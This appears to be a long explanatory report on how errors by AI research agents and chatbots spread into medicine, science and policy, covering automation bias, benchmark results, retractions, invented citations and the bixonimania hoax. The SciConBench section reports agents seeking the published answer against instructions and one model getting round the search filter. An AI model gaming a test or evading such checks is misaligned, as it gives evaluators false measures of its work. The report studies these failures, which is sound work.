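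The trial had no group without AI advice, so its results don't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Physicians given flawed advice scored lower than those given sound advice, but part of that gap may exist because the sound advice raised scores.

They also do not show that fluent writing was the cause, since all the advice came from the same model in a similar style. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

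The closest evidence comes from experiments on explanations of AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. An agent's explanations therefore do not necessarily help users notice its mistakes.

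A warning about a specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but it received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

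### Problems that nobody flags

Omission errors are harder to study because the user has no false statement to accept or reject. To notice one, a reader would have to wonder whether an agent's paper left out 30 runs, or whether a summary of medical evidence left out a trial. An AI's suggestion can also draw attention away from everything else. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) note in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people who get tired of searching through text or images may look only at the parts the AI has highlighted.

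The AI Replication Games tested whether researchers could find errors that no one had pointed out to them (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*). The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for mistakes in the papers. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as an assistant, and some had to let it do the work with as little guidance as possible.

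In *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams on assessing research reproducibility*, Brodeur and colleagues found that teams without AI detected significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams. AI-assisted teams detected 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones. AI-led teams were also weaker at testing whether a paper's results held up under other reasonable methods, trailing by 25 percentage points in proposing comprehensive tests of this kind and by 33 points in carrying them out.

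The journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), concludes more cautiously that AI assistance did not make most outcomes worse but brought no measurable advantage, and that teams using it detected fewer major errors. It also reports an autonomous reproduction rate of 37%, so AI could still be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise have time to check.

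These results fit the idea that people look less widely when an AI helps them, but the AI-assisted teams may simply have spent time writing prompts that the other teams spent reading code. The errors were in papers by human researchers, and the AI tools date from 2025 at the latest, so teams checking a current agent's work might do better or worse.

### Experts doing their own work

Some studies find little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations and counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Of the nine that found bias, five used online workers who had no stake in the task, and two tested experts on tasks unlike their usual ones. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic tasks.

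The review's count is a little unreliable, since its list of nine includes one study twice and its breakdown adds up to ten. The studies also differed in their tasks, not just their participants. Several that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them. Still, the pattern suggests that results from online workers may overstate how easily a scientist would accept a wrong result in their own field.

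*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares notes written by doctors in a working clinic with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to a wrong recommendation, because the researchers did not plant any.

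Experts can be badly misled even on a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
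|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had invented the suggestions and no patient depended on the ratings. Expertise and real consequences probably reduce automation bias, but nobody has established by how much.

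The damage from the bias also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of them, while the pathologists corrected an earlier mistake of their own in 477. Even if they had followed the model every time it was wrong, their corrections would have outnumbered the resulting errors. The papers in the previous section suggest that research agents are far less reliable than this model.

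### What acceptance costs the next experiment

When a scientist accepts a wrong result, the first cost is often a wasted experiment. Suppose an agent screens many hypotheses and passes on the promising ones as leads. Let π be the share of the hypotheses that are true, *s* the share of true hypotheses that the agent passes on (the true-positive rate), and *f* the share of false hypotheses that it passes on (the false-positive rate). The share of leads that are true is then

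π*s* / ( π*s* + (1 − π)*f* )

If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, an agent that passes on 80% of the true ones (*s*) and 10% of the false ones (*f*) gives the laboratory 40 true hypotheses and 95 false ones. A laboratory that tests all 135 does about 3.4 follow-up experiments for each true hypothesis.

Now suppose a silent error, such as a missing correction for contamination, doubles the false-positive rate.

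| Situation | True leads | All leads | Follow-ups per true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No silent error | 40 | 135 | 3.4 |
| False-positive rate rises to 20% | 40 | 230 | 5.8 |
| True-positive rate falls to 40% | 20 | 115 | 5.8 |

The last row shows a different error, one that makes the agent overlook half of the true hypotheses it would otherwise have found. The number of follow-ups per true lead is the same in both cases because it depends on the ratio of *f* to *s*:

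1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (*f* / *s*)

The losses are different, though. When the false-positive rate doubles, the laboratory does 95 extra experiments but still finds all 40 true leads. When the true-positive rate halves, it does fewer experiments than before and never tests 20 true hypotheses. The scientists see a shorter list and have no reason to think anything is missing.

Most laboratories cannot test every lead. If this laboratory has money for 50 experiments and picks leads at random, it can expect to find about 15 true leads without the silent error, and about nine when the error doubles the false-positive rate.

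The formula also shows that a higher false-positive rate adds more follow-ups per true lead in exploratory research, where fewer hypotheses are true and false ones make up more of the leads. If half of the hypotheses were true, doubling the false-positive rate would raise the number of follow-ups per true lead only from 1.13 to 1.25.

Review by a person helps only if it removes false leads without removing true ones. Suppose a scientist keeps every true lead and catches 31% of the false ones, the rate at which Beck's workers caught values that broke the definitions. In the case with 230 leads, this would remove about 59 and lower the number of follow-ups per true lead from 5.8 to 4.3, which is still higher than it would have been without the error. If the scientist also rejected 31% of the true leads, the ratio would stay at 5.8.

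These numbers are an illustration based on the assumptions that every follow-up costs the same and gives the right answer. None of the experiments described above measured what happened in the next experiment.

### A-Lab

A-Lab, an early example from materials science, shows how automated interpretation of data can affect both the next experiment and the published claim. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that this robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A-Lab was not a research agent of the current kind, but its workflow had a similar loop.

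1. Software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature for a target compound.
2. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged.
3. Machine-learning models compared the pattern with known and predicted structures and estimated how much of the product was the target.
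4. If the target made up more than half of the product, the run counted as a success. Otherwise, another program used the results to choose a new recipe.

A failure misread as a success at step 3 would therefore end the search for a better recipe and be counted as a new material.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked A-Lab's claimed successes by hand and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. In their view, the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns was unreliable, and about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds with a disordered structure.

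Disorder matters because the predicted structures gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal. In a real sample, two metals may be scattered randomly over the same positions. The two arrangements can have very similar diffraction patterns, but the ordered one produces some extra peaks, which are often weak. Software that checks for the ordered compound can match the main peaks and report a success even if the extra peaks are absent. A chemist would look for those peaks and check whether a disordered version was already known.

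Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but he defended the results and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which mixed, heated and measured the samples without help, but a weaker defence of the claim to have made new materials, because that claim depended on the part of the analysis a person could have done better. The team had the patterns before publication, so a closer look could have caught the problem without new experiments.

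## Evidence summaries for medicine and policy

Doctors and governments usually rely on summaries of many studies rather than on a single study. Research agents now write such summaries on request.

### From trials to guidelines

Evidence from medical trials usually reaches doctors in stages. Reviewers first write a systematic review, which means they fix a question in advance, look for every trial relevant to it and weigh the results together, often in a meta-analysis (a weighted average of the trials' results). A committee then turns the reviews into a guideline, which doctors follow. The best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international organisation, and one review can take more than two years.

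An agent can now attempt each step of a review:

- **Search:** finding the trials
- **Selection:** keeping those with the right patients, treatment, comparison and outcome
- **Extraction:** taking the result from each trial
- **Synthesis:** combining the results and stating how certain they are

Some benchmarks test part of this work. *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio* (2026) uses 442 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,000 articles, some of which are on the right topic but fail the selection criteria. *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) tests evidence extraction using 202 charts of trial results from Cochrane reviews.

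Agents can also shorten the chain. A patient or doctor who asks one whether a treatment works gets a conclusion that no reviewer or committee has seen. More than 80% of US physicians use AI systems in their professional work, according to Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*

### How one mistake changes the conclusion

Suppose three trials compare a painkiller with a placebo on a 100-point pain scale. A simple meta-analysis averages the trials' results *y*ᵢ, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

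pooled effect = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / (standard error of trial *i*)²

Trials A and B are small, with standard errors of 2, and find that the drug reduces pain by 6 and 4 points. Trial C is larger, with a standard error of 1, and finds that the drug increases pain by 2 points. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the pooled effect is (1.5 + 1 − 2) / 1.5, a reduction of about 0.3 points.

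| Step | Mistake | Pooled reduction in pain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.3 | −1.3 to 1.9 |
| Search | Misses trial C | 5.0 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| Selection | Adds a trial in patients with another illness (8 points less pain, standard error 1) | 3.4 | 2.2 to 4.6 |
| Extraction | Records trial C as 2 points less pain | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Synthesis | Leaves out that trial C lasted only two weeks | 0.3 | −1.3 to 1.9 |

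A missed trial, an ineligible trial and a reversed sign each make a drug with no clear effect look effective. Dropping the caveat doesn't change the numbers, so rerunning the calculation wouldn't reveal the error. But a reader might conclude that the drug doesn't help with long-term pain, even though the largest trial didn't study long-term pain.

### SciConBench

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the whole task, from search to conclusion. Its benchmark, SciConBench, began with 9,107 Cochrane reviews and had grown to 9,214 by October 2026. For each review, a language model turned the stated objectives into a question, and the agent searched the web and wrote a paragraph in answer. The review's expert-written conclusions served as the reference answer.

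A program then splits the agent's paragraph and the reference answer into atomic facts, each a single piece of information. "The drug lowers blood pressure but may cause falls" would become two facts. A language model labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. It also marks which reference facts the paragraph covers.

Suppose the agent's paragraph has *n* facts, of which the review supports *s* and contradicts *c*, and the paragraph covers *k* of the *m* reference facts. Then

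factual precision: *P* = (*s* / *n*) × (1 − *c* / *n*)

factual recall: *R* = *k* / *m*

factual F1: *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. If a paragraph contains 20 facts, and the review supports ten of them and contradicts two, precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the paragraph also covers four of ten reference facts, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.42.

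A true statement that the review doesn't mention lowers precision as much as an invented one does. Contradictions also lower F1 only slightly. In the example, F1 would have been 0.44 instead of 0.42 if the review had not mentioned the two contradicted facts, and the difference would be the same even if one of the contradictions reversed the main finding.

### Keeping the published answer out of reach

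Cochrane reviews are on the web, so an agent could look up the answer instead of working it out. Agents did try this during testing, Jung writes, although their instructions told them not to. The researchers therefore built a "clean room", a filter between the agent and the web. It removes search results that

- come from Cochrane's websites,
- have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or
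- appeared after the review, since they might repeat its findings.

It also blocks web pages whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. To keep models from answering from memory, the main test used only the 268 reviews published after every tested model's training data ended.

When the researchers checked 150 search results and pages by hand, the filter had caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of a target review. Some indirect leaks, such as news coverage, remained. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers added later, retrieved one review by sending an identifier it had memorised to another database, so they had to block that route. Perplexity's two systems use their own search engine, so the researchers could only give it a cutoff date and a list of up to 20 addresses to avoid.

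### The scores

| System | Precision, clean room | Recall, clean room | F1, clean room | F1, open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 0.357 | 0.243 | 0.237 | 0.351 |
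| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 0.384 | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.145 | 0.175 |

Sonar Deep Research answered only 100 of the 268 questions because of its cost. F1 is averaged over questions, so it does not equal the harmonic mean of the two preceding columns.

Every system did worse with clean-room search. GPT-5.1 scored 0.300 with it and 0.332 with no web access, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved, from 0.291 without web access to 0.297 with clean-room search. Searching the literature evidently helped these models very little unless they could find the finished review.

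Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room on a set of 185 newer reviews. Six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

The clean room shows how an agent might do on a question nobody has reviewed yet. If a good review exists, the agent should use it, so the open-web score is closer to what a user would get. Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer tools on the open web. Google's AI Mode scored 0.361, its AI Overview 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, 0.522. OpenEvidence covered only about half the reference facts, and its users may not notice what is missing or wrong, given how readily the physicians in the ChatGPT trial accepted flawed advice.

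When the researchers submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, the F1 was 0.95, so the scoring method alone does not explain the low scores. But this isn't a human baseline, because no experts answered the same questions under the same conditions. A second team of reviewers might word its conclusions differently or include different details.

### How often the conclusions contradict the review

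In the clean room, 45% to 81% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, depending on the system. That range mostly reflects the length of the conclusions. GPT-5.1 had the highest share and averaged 53 facts per conclusion, while DR Tulu had the lowest and averaged 16. As a share of all facts, contradictions were slightly less common for GPT-5.1 (4.5%) than for DR Tulu (5.3%).

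These percentages are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. If it wrongly marked 2% of harmless facts as contradictions, a conclusion with 30 such facts would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. The judge agreed with two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, but on the precision labels that was only about 70% of the time. The expert labels used to test it included only 19 contradictions. The share of facts that contradict the review, roughly 4–8% in the clean room, is therefore a better guide than the share of conclusions with at least one contradiction.

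Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions to see what went wrong. In one, Gemini 3 Pro claimed "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

In another case, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The researchers classify this as a wrong direction of effect, although the two statements are not exact opposites. The agent's statement may be accurate for the operation and trials it named, but a patient's family would still get the wrong idea about whether surgery can help.

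The researchers also read 20 records of agents at work. In 18, the agents synthesized evidence poorly, such as by overstating certainty or giving effect sizes that were in none of the sources. In six, they failed in searching for or selecting sources. Some agents had found the Cochrane review and still turned its "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment worked, an error that better search alone would not have prevented.

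### True statements that mislead

A summary can mislead even if the review supports every statement in it. Suppose a review of a drug reaches four conclusions: it lowers blood pressure, it has no clear effect on strokes, it causes more falls, and the evidence is of low certainty. An agent that reports only the lower blood pressure has a precision of 1. A doctor who reads its summary might prescribe the drug to an elderly patient to prevent a stroke, which would increase the patient's risk of falling without clear evidence that the drug prevents strokes.

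The omission does lower recall, which is 0.25 here and brings F1 down to 0.40. But recall weights every reference fact equally, so leaving out the falls lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. Longer conclusions in SciConBench tended to have higher recall but lower precision, so writing more isn't a reliable remedy.

### What a bad trial does to the evidence

SciConBench ends with the agent's paragraph, so it does not show what happens when a faulty result enters a review that others rely on. A study of human errors, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea. It started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials, most of them retracted because of problems with the data. People produced these trials, so the study shows how faulty trials affect the evidence that draws on them, but not how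 often agents produce faulty results.

The researchers found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the retracted trials in a meta-analysis. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, then recalculated each without those trials.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
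| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most of the results therefore kept their direction and significance. Meta-analyses with few trials were more likely to change, as were those of harmful side effects, 11.6% of which changed direction.

In 68 reviews, the change was large enough to substantially alter the conclusion, and 157 guidelines and similar documents had drawn on those reviews. One review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. Together, its four trials found slightly fewer mature follicles with letrozole, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the one retracted trial, the other three found significantly more. A 2019 guideline that used the review advised against offering letrozole's class of drug alone for unexplained infertility, because it had no benefit over clomiphene. The advice may still be right, since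 more follicles do not necessarily mean more births.

The figure of 157 does not count wrong recommendations. For example, another review found that patients had more nausea after surgery with the drug droperidol than with granisetron, but the difference disappeared when the 16 retracted trials, out of 19, were excluded. The guideline that cited this review did not use its finding of a difference.

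Removing sound trials can also change a meta-analysis, especially a small one, and the study did not measure that effect for comparison. Xu and colleagues compared trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, which could have helped. However, the percentages and confidence intervals they report for the second group are identical to those for a different, much larger subgroup, so one set is probably a copying error.

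About 38% of the 847 reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Only those reviewers could have known about a retraction. CRESS, a French research centre for epidemiology and statistics, reported that 74% of 50 affected reviews in leading medical journals appeared before the retraction. An agent that searches the literature faces the same problem, because a flawed trial looks like any other until someone retracts it.

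### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

Policy writers often choose studies directly instead of relying on a systematic review. On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on the causes of chronic disease in children. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the report's sources did not seem to exist. The report had 522 citations, according to Gizmodo.

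The invented references looked ordinary. One listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a study of adolescents' mental health and gave a journal, volume and issue. Keyes studies that subject, but she told NOTUS that she had not written the paper, and it does not appear in that issue. Another was cited for the claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases. Its supposed first author, Harold Farber, denied writing it. He added that even his real research, on one insurance programme in Texas, would not justify a claim about the whole country.

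The report also cited real studies for claims they did not support, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works as well as medication or better, but the review did not cover therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. Looking up each reference would have exposed the seven missing papers, but finding these errors required reading the studies.

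The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and expressed complete confidence in Kennedy. The White House published a new version of the report the same day. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, write that the new version replaced five of the seven references with different ones and two with real studies by the same authors. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, writes that the corrections introduced new errors. The health department said that the substance of the report remained the same. If so, the report's conclusions had never depended on the seven nonexistent studies, but readers could not have known that from the citations.

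The references were false. The named authors or their institutions disowned several of them, and the journals did not contain the papers. AI's part is less certain. Language models are known to invent plausible references, and The Washington Post reported that experts thought AI might have garbled the science. Asked whether the authors had used AI, Leavitt said she "can't speak to that", according to Food Ingredients First. The government did not explain that week how the references got into the report. Even if a chatbot supplied them, either it or a person could have misread the real studies. NOTUS did not trace any policy decision to the false references.

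## How an error enters later papers and later agents

Reporters looked up the commission's references within a week of publication. Few claims get that much attention, and later papers and AI systems can keep repeating a false one for years.

### How a false claim gains support

Suppose an agent's preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) reports that Gene S, the false marker from the contaminated RNA example, drives a disease. The preprint mentions that the finding comes from one small dataset. The claim can then gain support without anyone testing it:

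1. A second agent searches for work on the disease and retrieves the preprint's abstract. A human author could do the same, or copy the reference from another paper without opening it.
2. The new paper states that Gene S drives the disease and cites the preprint, but leaves out the small dataset.
3. A third author finds both papers and counts them as two sources.

A citation doesn't show whether the citing authors tested the claim or copied it. Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a study is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. One study raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. Three independent studies raise it to 96%, but if two of the three copied the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

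Some agent systems have their own literature, through which an error could pass from one paper to later ones. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a virtual research environment where agents submit papers to an archive. A reviewer agent assesses the papers, and later agents can read, cite and build on the accepted ones. Agents can preview an abstract without opening the paper, so an agent could cite a result without seeing its limitations.

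### A simple model of repetition

Let *R* be the average number of later studies that repeat a false claim unchecked because of each study that carries it. The original leads to *R* repetitions on average, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*), for *R* below 1

If *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The same formula gives the expected size of an outbreak in which each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

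Even when *R* is high, many false claims are never repeated. If the number of repetitions per claim follows a Poisson distribution with mean *R*, the share never repeated is *e*⁻ᴿ.

| *R* | Expected number of studies carrying the claim | False claims that nobody repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |

So an average of ten combines many claims that nobody repeated with a few that appear in dozens of studies.

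Small changes in checking have large effects when *R* is close to 1. If an average of three later studies take up a claim and 30% of them repeat it unchecked, *R* is 0.9. If 25% repeat it unchecked, *R* is 0.75, and the expected total falls from ten to four.

These values of *R* are illustrative. To estimate the real value, researchers would need a sample of claims known to be false, chosen without regard to how far they had spread. A sample of famous errors would make *R* look too high. Researchers would also have to find the later papers that used each claim, including those that didn't cite it, and read them to see which had repeated it unchecked. A citation count wouldn't be enough, because some papers cite a claim to dispute it. For studies by agents, researchers could also use the traces to see which sources each agent opened.

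*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes researchers giving groups of agents a topic or a whole field to work on. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts, proofs and programs that the researchers expected to need months to review them.

The model also treats *R* as constant. In practice, a claim in five papers is easier to find and looks better supported than a claim in one, so *R* may rise as the claim spreads and should fall if the claim is corrected.

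### An invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a skin condition that supposedly darkens the area around the eyes in people exposed to blue light from screens. They deliberately published this false claim in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

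The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section said the entire paper was made up. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

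Anyone who read only the abstract would have missed most of these clues. The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. Even the abstract contains an error, though, because it gives the blue light's wavelength as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

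Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity's search engine gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*.

The dates suggest that the chatbots first picked up the claim through web search rather than training. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The second, which lists Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) as its authors, followed on 6 May. Answers given in April came at most four days after the first preprint, which is very little time to train a model on new text and release it. The chatbots may have found the blog posts, which had been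 online since March. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the experiment mainly to show how training data reaches a model's answers, and later answers could have come from either search or training.

Some of the answers also followed direct questions about bixonimania, and such questions may make a chatbot more likely to treat the disease as real. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, she first got suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned blue light.

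### From the preprint to a journal

The claim entered the peer-reviewed literature on 27 November 2024, when the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The article calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. The sentence does not mention that the source was an unreviewed preprint or that it was a joke, although the web address in the reference list leads to a preprint server.

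The sentence comes right after a passage on screen time, which averaged 3.1 hours for patients with mild dark circles and 6.6 hours for those with severe dark circles. The invented disease was therefore a ready explanation for a pattern in real data. The patient data did not depend on the false reference.

How the reference got into the article is unclear. The authors might have found the preprint through a chatbot, but they could equally have used an ordinary search engine and read only the abstract, so this step may not have involved AI.

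Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation then made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This is plausible, but the preprints were still online, so the experiment could not separate their influence from the journal article's.

In March 2026, the chatbots were still giving mixed answers. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, then described it as real a few days later. Perplexity called it an emerging disease, which is close to the wording in *Cureus*, though the resemblance could be a coincidence.

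According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, OpenAI replied that its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones, and Google replied that the earlier responses came from older models. Older models may explain the answers from 2024, but not why ChatGPT contradicted itself nearly two years later. About a month after *Nature* published its article on the experiment, a Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, and it no longer recognised it as a medical term.

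The experiment tested chatbots, not research agents. An agent would have come across the statement that the paper was made up if it opened the full preprint, but not if it read only the abstract. The result also can't provide a value for *R*, because one peer-reviewed article is known to have repeated the claim but others may have done so unnoticed. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped some manuscripts that cited it, and those would have left no public record.

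### Retracted papers and invented references

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the article because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. Banchhor and her co-authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April.

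A retraction protects later readers only if they or their software find it. The *Cureus* notice is a separate document with its own identifier, and it does not contain the word "bixonimania". A program that searched for the disease by name could retrieve a saved copy of the article without the notice. To find the retraction, it would have to check the article's current status separately, as would a model trained on the article before it was retracted. The preprint server put "Withdrawn" in the title, which is harder to miss.

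The systematic reviews that included already retracted trials suggest that people overlook retractions too. A fair test of a research tool would include questions that a retracted paper seems to answer and similar questions that sound papers answer. The sound papers are needed because a tool that flagged every paper would score well if the test counted only warnings about retracted ones.

An invented reference cites a paper that doesn't exist, so anyone who looks it up can discover the problem at once, as NOTUS did with the report on children's health. But once a published paper lists the reference, other authors can copy it from there, and each new appearance makes it look more established.

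Osmanovic Thunström says that reports of fake references in academic papers have increased exponentially. But she gives no count, and some of the increase could come from more people looking for them. To measure propagation, a count would also have to tell apart fake references copied from an earlier paper and those invented by a language model.

Checking that references exist would not have kept bixonimania out of *Cureus*, because the citation had a working link to a preprint with a matching title. Someone had to read the preprint to see that it was a hoax.

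*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes treating publication as a provisional judgment and linking each correction to later work that depends on the disputed finding. Readers would then not have to search for corrections. The links would require a record of which conclusions depend on which sources, which an ordinary reference list does not provide. In the *Cureus* article's list, for example, a reference that supports a single sentence of the discussion looks the same as one that supports the method.

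### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, describes a project in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies. The project shows how agents treat one another's claims when they share a literature. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories run by people, posted their studies to a shared server, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of the project in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

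The agents caught some errors before others could build on them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of posting the original claim. One correction, quoted by Times Higher Education, began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". These corrections cover only the errors that agents noticed, so they do not show how many remained.

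Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was none. Suppose an agent tests two methods on 50 questions each, and the first gets 60% right and the second 70%. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the second method being about 9 points worse to 29 points better. Reporting "no effect" in the abstract would rule out a large improvement that is consistent with the data, and another agent that reads it may drop the idea without testing it.

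Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could call a model, and presented the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A later study that cited this collapse would be treating a software problem as evidence about self-improvement.

### Reviews with and without code

One laboratory founded a journal in the project's final week, with agents as authors, editors and referees. Referees who read only the text spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those disclosed the limitation. If half the drafts were broken, a draft that drew the objection would have a 52% chance of being broken, up from 50% before review.

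A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies.

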